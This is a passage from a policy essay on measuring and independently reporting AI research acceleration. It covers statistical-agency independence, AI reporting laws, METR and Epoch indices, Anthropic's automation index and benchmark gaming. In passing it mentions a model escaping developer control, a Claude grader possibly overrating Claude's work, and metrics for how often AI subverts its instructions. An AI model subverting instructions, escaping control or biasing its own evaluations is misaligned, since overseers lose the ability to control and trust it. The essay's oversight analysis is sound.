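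Greek prosecutors nevertheless charged Georgiou with inflating the deficit and so harming the state. The courts dropped that charge after years of proceedings. But in 2017 an appeal court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for sending the revised figures to Eurostat without first putting them to a vote of ELSTAT's board. Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that the supreme court had denied Georgiou a fair hearing, because it gave no reasons for not granting a request to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

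Georgiou was formally independent. The European code of practice gave the head of a statistics office sole responsibility for deciding on methods and releases, and a board that could vote on a deficit figure would have undermined that. But Greece had no rule protecting statisticians from personal prosecution for their professional decisions, either during the job or after it. In 2015, too late to help Georgiou, the EU tightened its own law to state that heads of statistics offices alone decide on methods and on the content and timing of releases.

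AI monitors may also face personal risk. An assessor who reports that a company has crossed a danger threshold could reduce the company's value by billions and might be sued even if the assessment is correct. A law that gave assessors control over their reports but no immunity for reporting in good faith would repeat the Greek mistake.

### The United States: dismissal for an unwelcome number

President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, on 1 August 2025, hours after a report showed weak hiring and large downward revisions for the two previous months. He claimed that the figures were "rigged", according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026) reports that he offered no evidence for this claim and that no evidence of manipulation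 has emerged before or since.

The bureau's staff controlled their methods, but their commissioner had no protection from dismissal. Nobody needed to detect the pressure on the bureau because the president announced it. The administration had earlier disbanded outside boards that advised the bureau and the Commerce Department on economic data, and their members might have noticed subtler pressure.

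The president first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A deputy commissioner ran the bureau until 7 August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47. Matsumoto had worked at the bureau since 2015, though he was on leave at the White House when the president chose him. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in method and that the bureau would announce it in advance. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that she was much less worried about him than about Antoni.

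Hours before the vote, the bureau had published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. It had also reported job losses in some months. Like a company's admission that it has crossed a threshold, these reports are reassuring because they went against the publisher's interests, but good news from the bureau is now harder to interpret.

Underfunding has done more visible damage than interference. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. The bureau had also cut the sample of prices behind its consumer index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indices because it had too few resources. The administration also plans to remove job protections from an estimated 50,000 federal employees who work on policy. Groshen fears that the plan will include statisticians, although they do not make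 policy.

A bill in Congress would address the missing protection by letting a president remove the heads of four statistical agencies only for cause, such as neglect of duty or malfeasance, according to The Census Project's *Statistical Agency Integrity and Independence Act* (2026). Its sponsor introduced the bill within days of the dismissal, and the House referred it to three committees.

Such a law might not survive in court. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress cannot stop a president from removing members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably covers other commissions that regulate companies, judge cases or sue in federal court. On the same day the Court upheld job protection for the Federal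 Reserve's governors, citing the central bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI monitor would not have.

The Court held that an agency exercises the president's power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", but did not settle whether a body that only measures and publishes also does so. A monitor that could not compel companies to do anything would therefore have a better argument for secure tenure than one that could demand their records, but it would have to rely on companies' goodwill. Congress could give one agency the power to collect evidence and another the job of publishing conclusions, although the publisher would then depend on what the collecting agency chose to pass on.

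The Congressional Research Service also describes ways to limit a president's influence without restricting removal, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. These would suit a regulator better than a monitor. If a monitor needed a quorum to publish, a president could block publication by dismissing enough of its members.

### What AI laws require, and from whom

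The main AI reporting laws impose duties on companies. The three American state laws and the EU's AI Act apply their strictest rules to the developers of the most advanced models.

| Law | Takes effect | What the largest developers must supply |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, notice of critical safety incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries for a state office of catastrophic risks from models used internally |
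| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, and an independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for duties on general-purpose models, with enforcement a year later | Notice that a model may pose systemic risk, evaluations of it, and reports of serious incidents |

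California's law comes closest to covering AI that speeds up AI research because it applies to internal use, and a company may use such a model internally for months before launch. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This places some legal limits on how a company words its report, which the developer's own policy leaves almost entirely to its discretion.

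The public sees much less than the state office does. The law exempts the internal-use risk summaries from California's public records act. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and combined information on safety incidents, but the report does not have to cover the risk summaries. A state official could therefore hold a company's warning about an internal model and have no obligation to tell anyone outside government. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that must issue annual reports, which makes it more like a public monitor.

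The laws also target catastrophic harm. California's definition covers events such as an AI-assisted attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or a model that escapes its developer's control and causes harm on that scale. A doubling of a company's research pace would not by itself require a report.

The gap matters because the public evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating conflicts. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggested faster growth in capabilities with its Mythos models, whereas independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. The institute proposes that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research, but it asks companies and industry bodies to provide information on the trend itself. Even under this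 proposal, an outside estimate of acceleration might therefore depend on what companies volunteer.

Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It may do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone and must publish their interests. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

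An alert allows the Commission to investigate but does not force it to act. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the alert, and its confidentiality rules protect companies' trade secrets. The panel has professional independence and a guaranteed way to alert the Commission, but it has no guaranteed way to inform the public. If the Commission set an alert aside, outsiders might never learn that the panel had sent one. The EU could borrow the British rule for ministers who refuse an assessment and require the Commission to announce each alert within a fixed time and publish its reasons for acting or not.

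### Government institutes on borrowed ground

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart are the two governments' best-known AI evaluators, and neither was created by statute. British ministers set up theirs within the technology department in November 2023. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and shifted its emphasis towards security. They could do this without legislation because no Act of Parliament fixed its mandate. The technology secretary said in November 2024 that legislation the following year would make the institute an independent body, but 2025 ended without a bill.

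The institute has still published uncomfortable findings. In December 2025, for example, it disclosed that its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had examined. Those findings embarrassed companies more than ministers, so they provide little evidence of what the institute could publish if a minister objected. The UK Statistics Authority, by contrast, is a statutory body with its own board and reports directly to the country's four legislatures.

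The American center has changed more. The Commerce Department set it up in its standards agency as the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Informal reporting does not prove that anyone has altered a finding, but it leaves no public record. A British minister who wants to direct the Statistics Board, by contrast, has to publish the instruction.

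The center would need its own law with protections equivalent to those of the statistical agencies, above all the right to publish without clearance. The 2024 regulation covers bodies that mainly produce statistics, and it defines a statistical purpose as describing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. As an AI monitor, the center has to name the company and often the model.

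In June 2026 a House committee advanced Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write the center into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The IFP proposes giving the center at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. Both proposals would make the center harder to abolish or underfund, but it could advise officials well without publishing anything for the public.

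*Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes another proposal from that month, a bipartisan House plan to put existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years. If the override reached laws like California's, Congress would strengthen the federal evaluator but remove legal duties that produce evidence for it to evaluate.

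### The case against writing it into law

Legislatures are slow, and a law can oblige experts to keep publishing a measure they no longer trust. British statisticians concluded that the formula for the UK's retail prices index tends to overstate inflation, and they advise people not to use it. The index lost its status as a National Statistic in 2013, but an Act of Parliament still requires them to publish it every month. Parliament also required the Chancellor's consent for any fundamental change that would seriously harm holders of certain government bonds. In 2019 the UK Statistics Authority asked to bring the index into line with a better one, but the government refused to allow the change before 2030.

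AI benchmarks become obsolete much faster than price indices, so a law that named a specific benchmark could be out of date before it took effect. California's law partly addresses this problem by having a state department recommend updates to its definitions each year, though the legislature still has to adopt them. Obsolescence is a much weaker objection to a law that sets who may publish, how often, and without whose permission, because those rules don't depend on which test is best this year.

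Secrecy is a harder problem because a government monitor may learn things that would help attackers or reveal a company's methods, and a law would have to let it withhold them. In the earlier example, the monitor prefers calm and has evidence in 80% of cases, and without secrecy rules its silence raised the audience's belief in self-acceleration to 0.68. If secrecy blocks half of its reports, regardless of what they contain, then out of 100 cases the monitor is silent in all 30 self-accelerating ones and 42 calm ones, so the belief after silence is only 0.42. An audience with a threshold of 0.5 no longer acts, and the monitor can pass off bad news it chose to withhold as a report it was not allowed to publish.

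The law could require the monitor to declare each time secrecy alone has stopped a report, which would account for 40 of the hundred cases. Of the 32 cases with neither a report nor a declaration, 18 would be self-accelerating. The belief that a case is self-accelerating, given silence, would then be 0.56, and the monitor would again have something to lose by staying silent. Someone with security clearance would have to confirm that the declarations were true, or the monitor would use false ones to hide its other reasons for not publishing. California's law applies a version of this idea to companies. They may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

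Politicians can also use the law against the people it should protect. Argentina's government fined private economists under existing commercial law, and Greek prosecutors used a rule about board votes to win a criminal conviction. A statute that makes one body the official source on AI progress gives the government a single body to capture and a reason to dismiss everyone else as unofficial. Argentines had a more accurate idea of inflation because provincial offices, academics and opposition politicians kept publishing their own figures. A law that creates an official AI monitor should therefore protect independent researchers who publish estimates that contradict it.

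## Can a formula take the place of judgment?

A law can protect the people who assess AI progress without telling them how to reach their conclusions. A mechanical indicator leaves them less discretion. After publishing the formula and naming the inputs, the monitor only has to calculate the result on publication day. It cannot soften an unwelcome result without changing an input or abandoning the formula, and outsiders who have the inputs can detect both.

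People still have to choose a formula's inputs, weights and baseline, but they do it earlier. A formula chosen before the data exist is a reporting rule, which may be slanted but applies to good and bad news alike. If people choose the formula after seeing the data, it adds no commitment, because a monitor that tries five formulas and publishes the one it likes has about as much freedom as one that writes its verdict by hand. Economists know this trade-off between formulas and judgment well, because the United States has both a formula and a committee for deciding whether a recession has begun.

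### Two ways to call a recession

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed the formula in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households. It is the average unemployment rate over the latest three months minus the lowest three-month average from the previous 12 months. A result of 0.5 percentage points or more signals that a recession has started.

On revised data, the Sahm rule detected every US recession from 1970 to 2020, usually within a few months of its start, and gave no false alarms in between. This record slightly overstates the rule's reliability, because Sahm chose the half-point threshold after seeing the first seven of those recessions. Only the eighth, in 2020, tested the rule on new data, and that recession was obvious without a formula.

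The next signal was wrong. Unemployment averaged 4.13% over May, June and July 2024 (4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%). The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.6%, so the July figures, published on 2 August, produced a reading of 0.53. Output and employment kept growing for the rest of the year, and Sahm herself had doubted that a recession was under way. The formula does not distinguish between layoffs, the main source of rising unemployment in a recession, and new workers entering the labour force faster than employers hire them. Those new workers, many of them immigrants, accounted for part of the 2024 rise.

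The committee belongs to the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit. Its members, all academic economists, look for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. They examine income, employment, spending, sales and industrial production without fixed weights, and wait until the answer is clear. In December 2008 they announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The Sahm rule had given its signal in the first half of 2008.

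The committee can also recognise an unusual case. The 2020 slump lasted only two months, too short for the usual definition, but the members judged that its depth and breadth made up for that. They announced its start within four months.

The better method depends on how the audience will use the result. A government that wants to support households during a slump cannot wait a year for certainty, and a false alarm costs it some unnecessary payments. A historian would rather wait for the right date. The committee also decides when to announce. Its December 2008 announcement came four weeks after a presidential election. Nothing suggests that the members delayed it because of the election, but they had no fixed release calendar that would have ruled this out.

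Even a simple formula can need a human decision. Sahm's definition does not cover a missing month, so anyone who kept calculating the indicator after the 2025 shutdown had to decide how to fill the gap in October's unemployment figures.

A designer of AI indicators has a harder job than Sahm did. She could test candidate thresholds against seven recessions, but there is no comparable record of self-accelerating AI progress for calibrating an alarm.

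### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in units of human working time. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them. It then runs the model on each task and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *b* determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person four hours, though it may finish in minutes. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and estimates how long the horizon takes to double.

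The human times are less certain than they look. METR averages the times of people who succeeded at a task and treats the result as exact. For tasks that nobody completed, it uses an estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

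The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation. If METR had overestimated all its human times by a factor of two, every model's horizon would be double what it should be, but the time between doublings would be unchanged. So the indicator is better evidence of pace than of whether a model can do a day's work. The pace could still be distorted if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because it would then understate how long those tasks take a typical person. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more of METR's data.

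The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. In early 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which added more long tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the new estimates, put current growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. An analyst has to score the same models on both sets of tasks to tell how much of the difference comes from faster progress and how much from the change in tasks.

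Whether a horizon is accelerating depends on the scale used to measure it. If it grows from one hour to two and then to four over equal periods, the second gain is twice the first in hours, but the pace is constant in doublings. METR uses doublings, which is sensible for something that grows exponentially, but people have to choose the scale because the formula can't determine it.

### One score from many benchmarks

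Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to compare models that have taken different tests. It assumes that each model has a single capability, *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets a high rating even if nobody ran it on the easy ones. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

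The main choice is which benchmarks to include. A single index averages abilities that may grow at different rates, so one made up mostly of coding tests can accelerate while one made up mostly of mathematics does not. Anthropic computes its own version of Epoch's index, called AECI. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of why AECI had grown faster than Epoch's index. His best guess is that AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps on its own, while mathematics drives the upper end of Epoch's. Todd would watch AECI more closely, because coding agents matter more for a feedback loop in AI research. His reason is good, but it is still a judgment about what to measure, and a monitor that wanted a less alarming result could find an equally good reason to prefer Epoch's index.

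### Claude grades Claude's share of the work

Both of those indicators measure what models can do in tests. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an indicator that describes what models do inside the company, along with figures on the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power.

The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels for self-driving cars. At AL0, people work without AI. At AL1 and AL2, AI assists them. At AL3, AI does a meaningful share of a task under close human guidance. At AL4, a person gives a broad instruction and supervises while AI does most of the work. At AL5, AI works fully autonomously.

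*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic applied the scale. The company sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model then assigned the automation level.

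The index for August 2026 showed Claude leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

An increase that large probably reflects a real change, but its size depends partly on where AL4 begins. With so much of the work already at AL3, a modest improvement could move many tasks to AL4 at about the same time. The share also depends on whether it is measured in tasks or hours. Suppose a team has nine tasks that take an hour each and one that takes 31 hours. If Claude leads the nine short ones, it leads 90% of the tasks but less than a quarter of the hours.

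The date of the sample can affect the result, just as a price index depends on whether its basket of goods comes from the start or the end of the period. Anthropic's staff had months before July 2026 to take on more of the work that Claude does well. A sample from February might contain less of that work and show a smaller rise.

The grader is a Claude model, which might overrate other Claude models' contributions, or underrate them if the written records leave out what AI did. A constant bias would distort the index's level more than its trend, but the bias may change whenever Anthropic uses a newer grader. The company could reduce this doubt by grading old and new samples with the same model and having people grade some of them without seeing the model's grades. Anthropic calls the index a prototype and plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its underlying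 data.

The index also does not measure acceleration. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the index records how people and AI divide the work, not whether AI is as good at research as people are. Claude could lead most tasks in a laboratory even if computing power limited the laboratory's progress.

### How much choice is left in "twice as fast"?

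In its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR used an index to estimate the pace of progress, comparing the growth of Anthropic's AECI scores since October 2025 with their earlier growth. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report most of the estimates below.

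| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's analysis with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| An outsider's fit, with a one-off jump at the Mythos models | 1.63 |

The 95% interval covers the uncertainty within METR's main analysis but not the choice of that analysis, so a reader could easily mistake it for the full uncertainty. The 1.4 figure lies outside the interval, and the alternatives extend beyond it at both ends. To explain the 1.4, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A larger sample of test questions would not resolve either possibility, because neither is a matter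 of statistical noise.

The interval also excludes uncertainty about whether the index measures the right thing. EconoTimes reports METR's warning that AECI results may not carry over to broader, less clearly defined work. METR also acknowledged that models overfitted to the benchmarks could have inflated its estimate. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 allows for some of this, but METR chose that range by judgment.

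Several of the choices concern which models to count and how to date them. Mowshowitz notes that if only public models are counted, one could argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding unreleased models weakens that argument and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Unreleased models have no launch date, but according to Brinsa, METR could date them by the day most Anthropic employees got access. An analyst who did this for unreleased models but used launch dates for the others would exaggerate recent progress. If the last model in a 12-month series reached staff two months before its launch, using the earlier date for that model alone would raise the measured slope by a fifth.

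Where the "new" period starts matters even more. After finishing Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic examined its ECI trend using more than one breakpoint. Growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 (a factor of 1.86) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, but from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of more than four) with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6. So few models followed the later break that a single strong one largely determined the slope.

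To illustrate the effect of the baseline, suppose an index starts at 100 and reaches 112, 118, 126 and 142 at the end of years 1 to 4. A monitor has promised to issue a warning if progress has at least doubled.

| Baseline period | Earlier pace (points a year) | Recent pace (points a year) | Acceleration | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 8.7 | 16 | 1.8 | No |
| Years 2 and 3 | 7 | 16 | 2.3 | Yes |
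| Year 3 only | 8 | 16 | 2.0 | Yes, just |
| Fastest earlier year (year 1) | 12 | 16 | 1.3 | No |
| Years 1 and 2, with years 3 and 4 as the recent period | 9 | 12 | 1.3 | No |

Every row uses the same scores and correct arithmetic. A monitor that picks its row after year 4 can reach either verdict, so whether Anthropic has met its threshold depends on the threshold's wording as well as the number two.

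Changing the baseline can also change the explanation for a speedup. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2026) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's best models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's own models did not start improving faster until late 2025. On this reading, each company has sped up once. Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI, rather than being the first to benefit from AI that does research. METR's judgment that most of the current acceleration is due to AI contradicts this, but it draws on evidence the public cannot see.

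The formula was still useful because it gave critics a specific chart to redraw, which a verdict reached by discussion alone would not have done. Within days, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart using other subsets of models. METR had argued against a single jump with no change in pace. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well.

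### What happens when the tasks run out

The ECI formula shows why saturation damages an index even before the best models score 100%. Turning a score *s* back into capability requires ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which rises by 0.41 between 50% and 60% but by 0.70 between 98% and 99%. One more correct answer in a hundred at the top therefore counts for more than ten in the middle, and a few ambiguous questions can move the result. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 98%, and the benchmark can't measure improvement beyond that.

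The time horizon has a similar limit. If a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% beyond the task lengths METR has measured, so the horizon is an extrapolation. Adding longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on them.

Progress can appear to stall when the benchmarks in an index are saturated. A monitor that would rather not raise alarm then gets a reassuring number by following its published formula, and it can present its inaction as discipline. This would be harder if the formula required dropping saturated benchmarks, such as any on which the best model exceeds 90%, and if the monitor had replacement tests ready beforehand.

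Measurements that don't use benchmarks can also become unreliable over time. METR's first trial of programmers' productivity found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower in early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the larger follow-up trial became unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably biased the estimated speed-up downwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. If METR had promised to publish the estimate whatever happened, keeping that promise would have misled readers.

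### When the number has consequences

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once governments use them for control. In the early 2000s, for example, ambulance services in England had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the limit.

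AI companies already compete on benchmarks. In April 2025 Meta advertised Llama 4's high position on a popular leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had earned that position with a version customised for conversation. The model it released was different and ranked far lower. Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the leaderboard beforehand, much like a sender that runs hidden tests and publishes only its best result.

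Those incentives push scores up, but an alarm threshold can push them down, because a company that wants to stay below it has good reason not to improve on the tests that count. The company could also reclassify its work. For example, requiring a person to approve one intermediate step might move a task from AL4 to AL3 on Anthropic's automation scale, even if the person approved everything.

A recent proposal would attach larger consequences to a formula. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the trend in his company's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it receives any further training. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*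 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but says it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One weakness is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A company that had reached its limit could put more computing power into that stage and make its models more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

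It helps not to reward people for raising the indicator. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and that it does not reward staff for lines of code. Such rewards would make the figure an even less reliable measure of productivity.

Secret test questions also make gaming harder, since a company can't train on questions it hasn't seen. But secrecy removes part of the advantage of a formula, because outsiders can no longer recompute the result. As a compromise, an independent body could hold the current questions and publish them when it retires them, so that anyone can check old scores.

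### Changing a formula in the open

An AI indicator will need frequent repairs because of saturation and gaming. Each repair brings back discretion, so the monitor has to show that it is changing the indicator to improve the measurement and not to get a particular result.

Statistics agencies have ways to prepare users for a change of formula. In April 1998, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a new way of averaging prices within most categories of its consumer price index, to allow for shoppers who switch to cheaper versions of a product. It estimated that the change would lower measured inflation by about 0.2 percentage points a year, and adopted the new method in January 1999. Users therefore knew the direction and rough size of the effect before they saw a figure that included it.

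The bureau did not revise the official index for earlier years, because pensions and contracts already depended on it. It publishes a separate research series that recalculates past inflation with current methods. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, does revise its official figures for past years. When it began counting research and development as investment in 2013, it recalculated GDP back to 1929 so that the new definition would not look like a burst of growth.

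AI indicators need both an updated version and a frozen one. Each time Epoch adds a benchmark and refits its index, the scores of older models can change, because all the scores are estimated together. The refitted index gives the best current picture of the trend. But a threshold that a company promised in July to respect needs a frozen version. Otherwise, an update to the index could move the company above or below the threshold without any new model. Archiving every version with its data would let outsiders see which changes came from the models and which from the method.

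American agencies give three reports' notice of a change of method. For a quarterly AI index, that would mean waiting about nine months, by which time the old tests might be useless. A monitor could publish the old and new versions of the index side by side during the notice period, starting before it knows what the new version will show for the next generation of models.

### Several indicators or one?

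Another response to the weaknesses of each indicator is to use many. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research, how fast AI is progressing and whether people can still oversee the work. It argues that no single metric tracks automation or its effects perfectly, but that each can compensate for weaknesses in the others.

Some of their metrics resemble the ones above, such as tests of research ability, trials that compare people with AI, and staff surveys. Others use records that a company keeps anyway, including the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and capital's share of research spending. A third group concerns control: how often staff use AI for high-stakes decisions, which permissions AI systems have, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI subverts its instructions. Metrics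 can be more informative in combination. Chan and colleagues would see cause for serious concern if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in AI's work, even if neither trend was alarming alone.

They divide the work by who can get the data. Companies could start with surveys and headcounts. Outside groups could estimate headcounts and computing power from public sources. Governments could collect sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but hide a single company pulling ahead.

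A set of metrics is harder to game than one number, but somebody has to decide what a mixed result means, and a monitor can make that decision in advance too. Suppose it tracks five independent metrics, each of which gives a false alarm in 10% of calm periods and detects 70% of real accelerations.

| Rule for the overall alarm | False alarms in calm periods | Real accelerations detected |
|---|---|---|
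| Any one of the five | 41% | 99.8% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 84% |
| All five | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring three of the five metrics does better than any single metric on both counts. Requiring only one suits an audience that mainly fears a missed warning, while requiring all five would let a company that wants to avoid alarms ignore most real accelerations. A monitor that waits for the results before setting the rule can choose among these different alarms.

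The table also assumes that the metrics err independently, but metrics built on the same benchmarks do not. If models overfit to those benchmarks, all the indices that use them will rise together. Staff surveys, spending records and test scores go wrong for different reasons, so agreement among them is better evidence of acceleration than agreement among three benchmark indices.

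## Who should check the method, and what must they be free to publish?

However many metrics a monitor combines, its staff must choose the tasks, clean the data and word mixed results. Readers can compare a published verdict with a published threshold and notice a missed date, but they can't see an analyst drop an awkward benchmark. A methodology review lets outside reviewers examine the work itself and report departures from the announced rule that readers would miss.

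The 0.3 example gives an idea of what this is worth. Suppose the monitor wants action and its official rule is honest but binds it only half the time (χ = 0.5). Out of 100 cases it sounds 30 true alarms and 35 false ones, and the audience ignores them all. Now let a reviewer examine every alarm and publicly expose 60% of the false ones. Only 14 false alarms survive, so a surviving alarm is right 68% of the time. The audience acts on it and decides correctly in 86 cases instead of 70, exactly as it would if χ had risen to 0.8. In general, a reviewer who exposes a share *d* of false alarms raises credibility to

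χ + (1 − χ)*d*.

The audience here would listen if the reviewer exposed at least one false alarm in seven. This assumes that the reviewer never condemns a true alarm and that the audience knows how accurate the reviewer is.

To expose a false alarm, a reviewer needs the expertise to recognise a bad analysis, access to the work, enough independence to be willing to object, and freedom to publish the objection. If each of these holds 80% of the time, independently of the others, *d* is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If any one is missing, *d* is zero. A reviewer who has expertise and full access but cannot publish therefore adds nothing to χ, although the monitor can still advertise the review.

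Independence is the hardest condition to judge from outside, and the best evidence on it comes from pollution audits. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013. Auditors chosen by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once,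 we can't tell how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

### A permanent reviewer of statistics

Britain has a standing body for this work, the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR). The UK Statistics Authority set it up in 2016, after a review by the economist Charles Bean called for more independent scrutiny of economic statistics. The OSR checks official figures against the Code of Practice, grants or withdraws accreditation, and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine departments or change their figures.

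Its hardest case has been the Labour Force Survey, the source of the British unemployment rate. About half the households approached took part in the early 2010s, but by 2023 only about 17% did. In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics judged the estimates too unreliable to publish and replaced them with experimental ones based on payroll and benefit records. The office resumed publishing the survey estimates in February 2024, without accreditation and labelled "official statistics in development". The OSR reviewed the survey and its planned replacement, told the office to explain the uncertainty better, and checked on its progress. In April 2025, in a wider review of economic statistics, the OSR asked the office to acknowledge quality problems more fully and to publish a properly funded plan for fixing them. The office published a plan that June.

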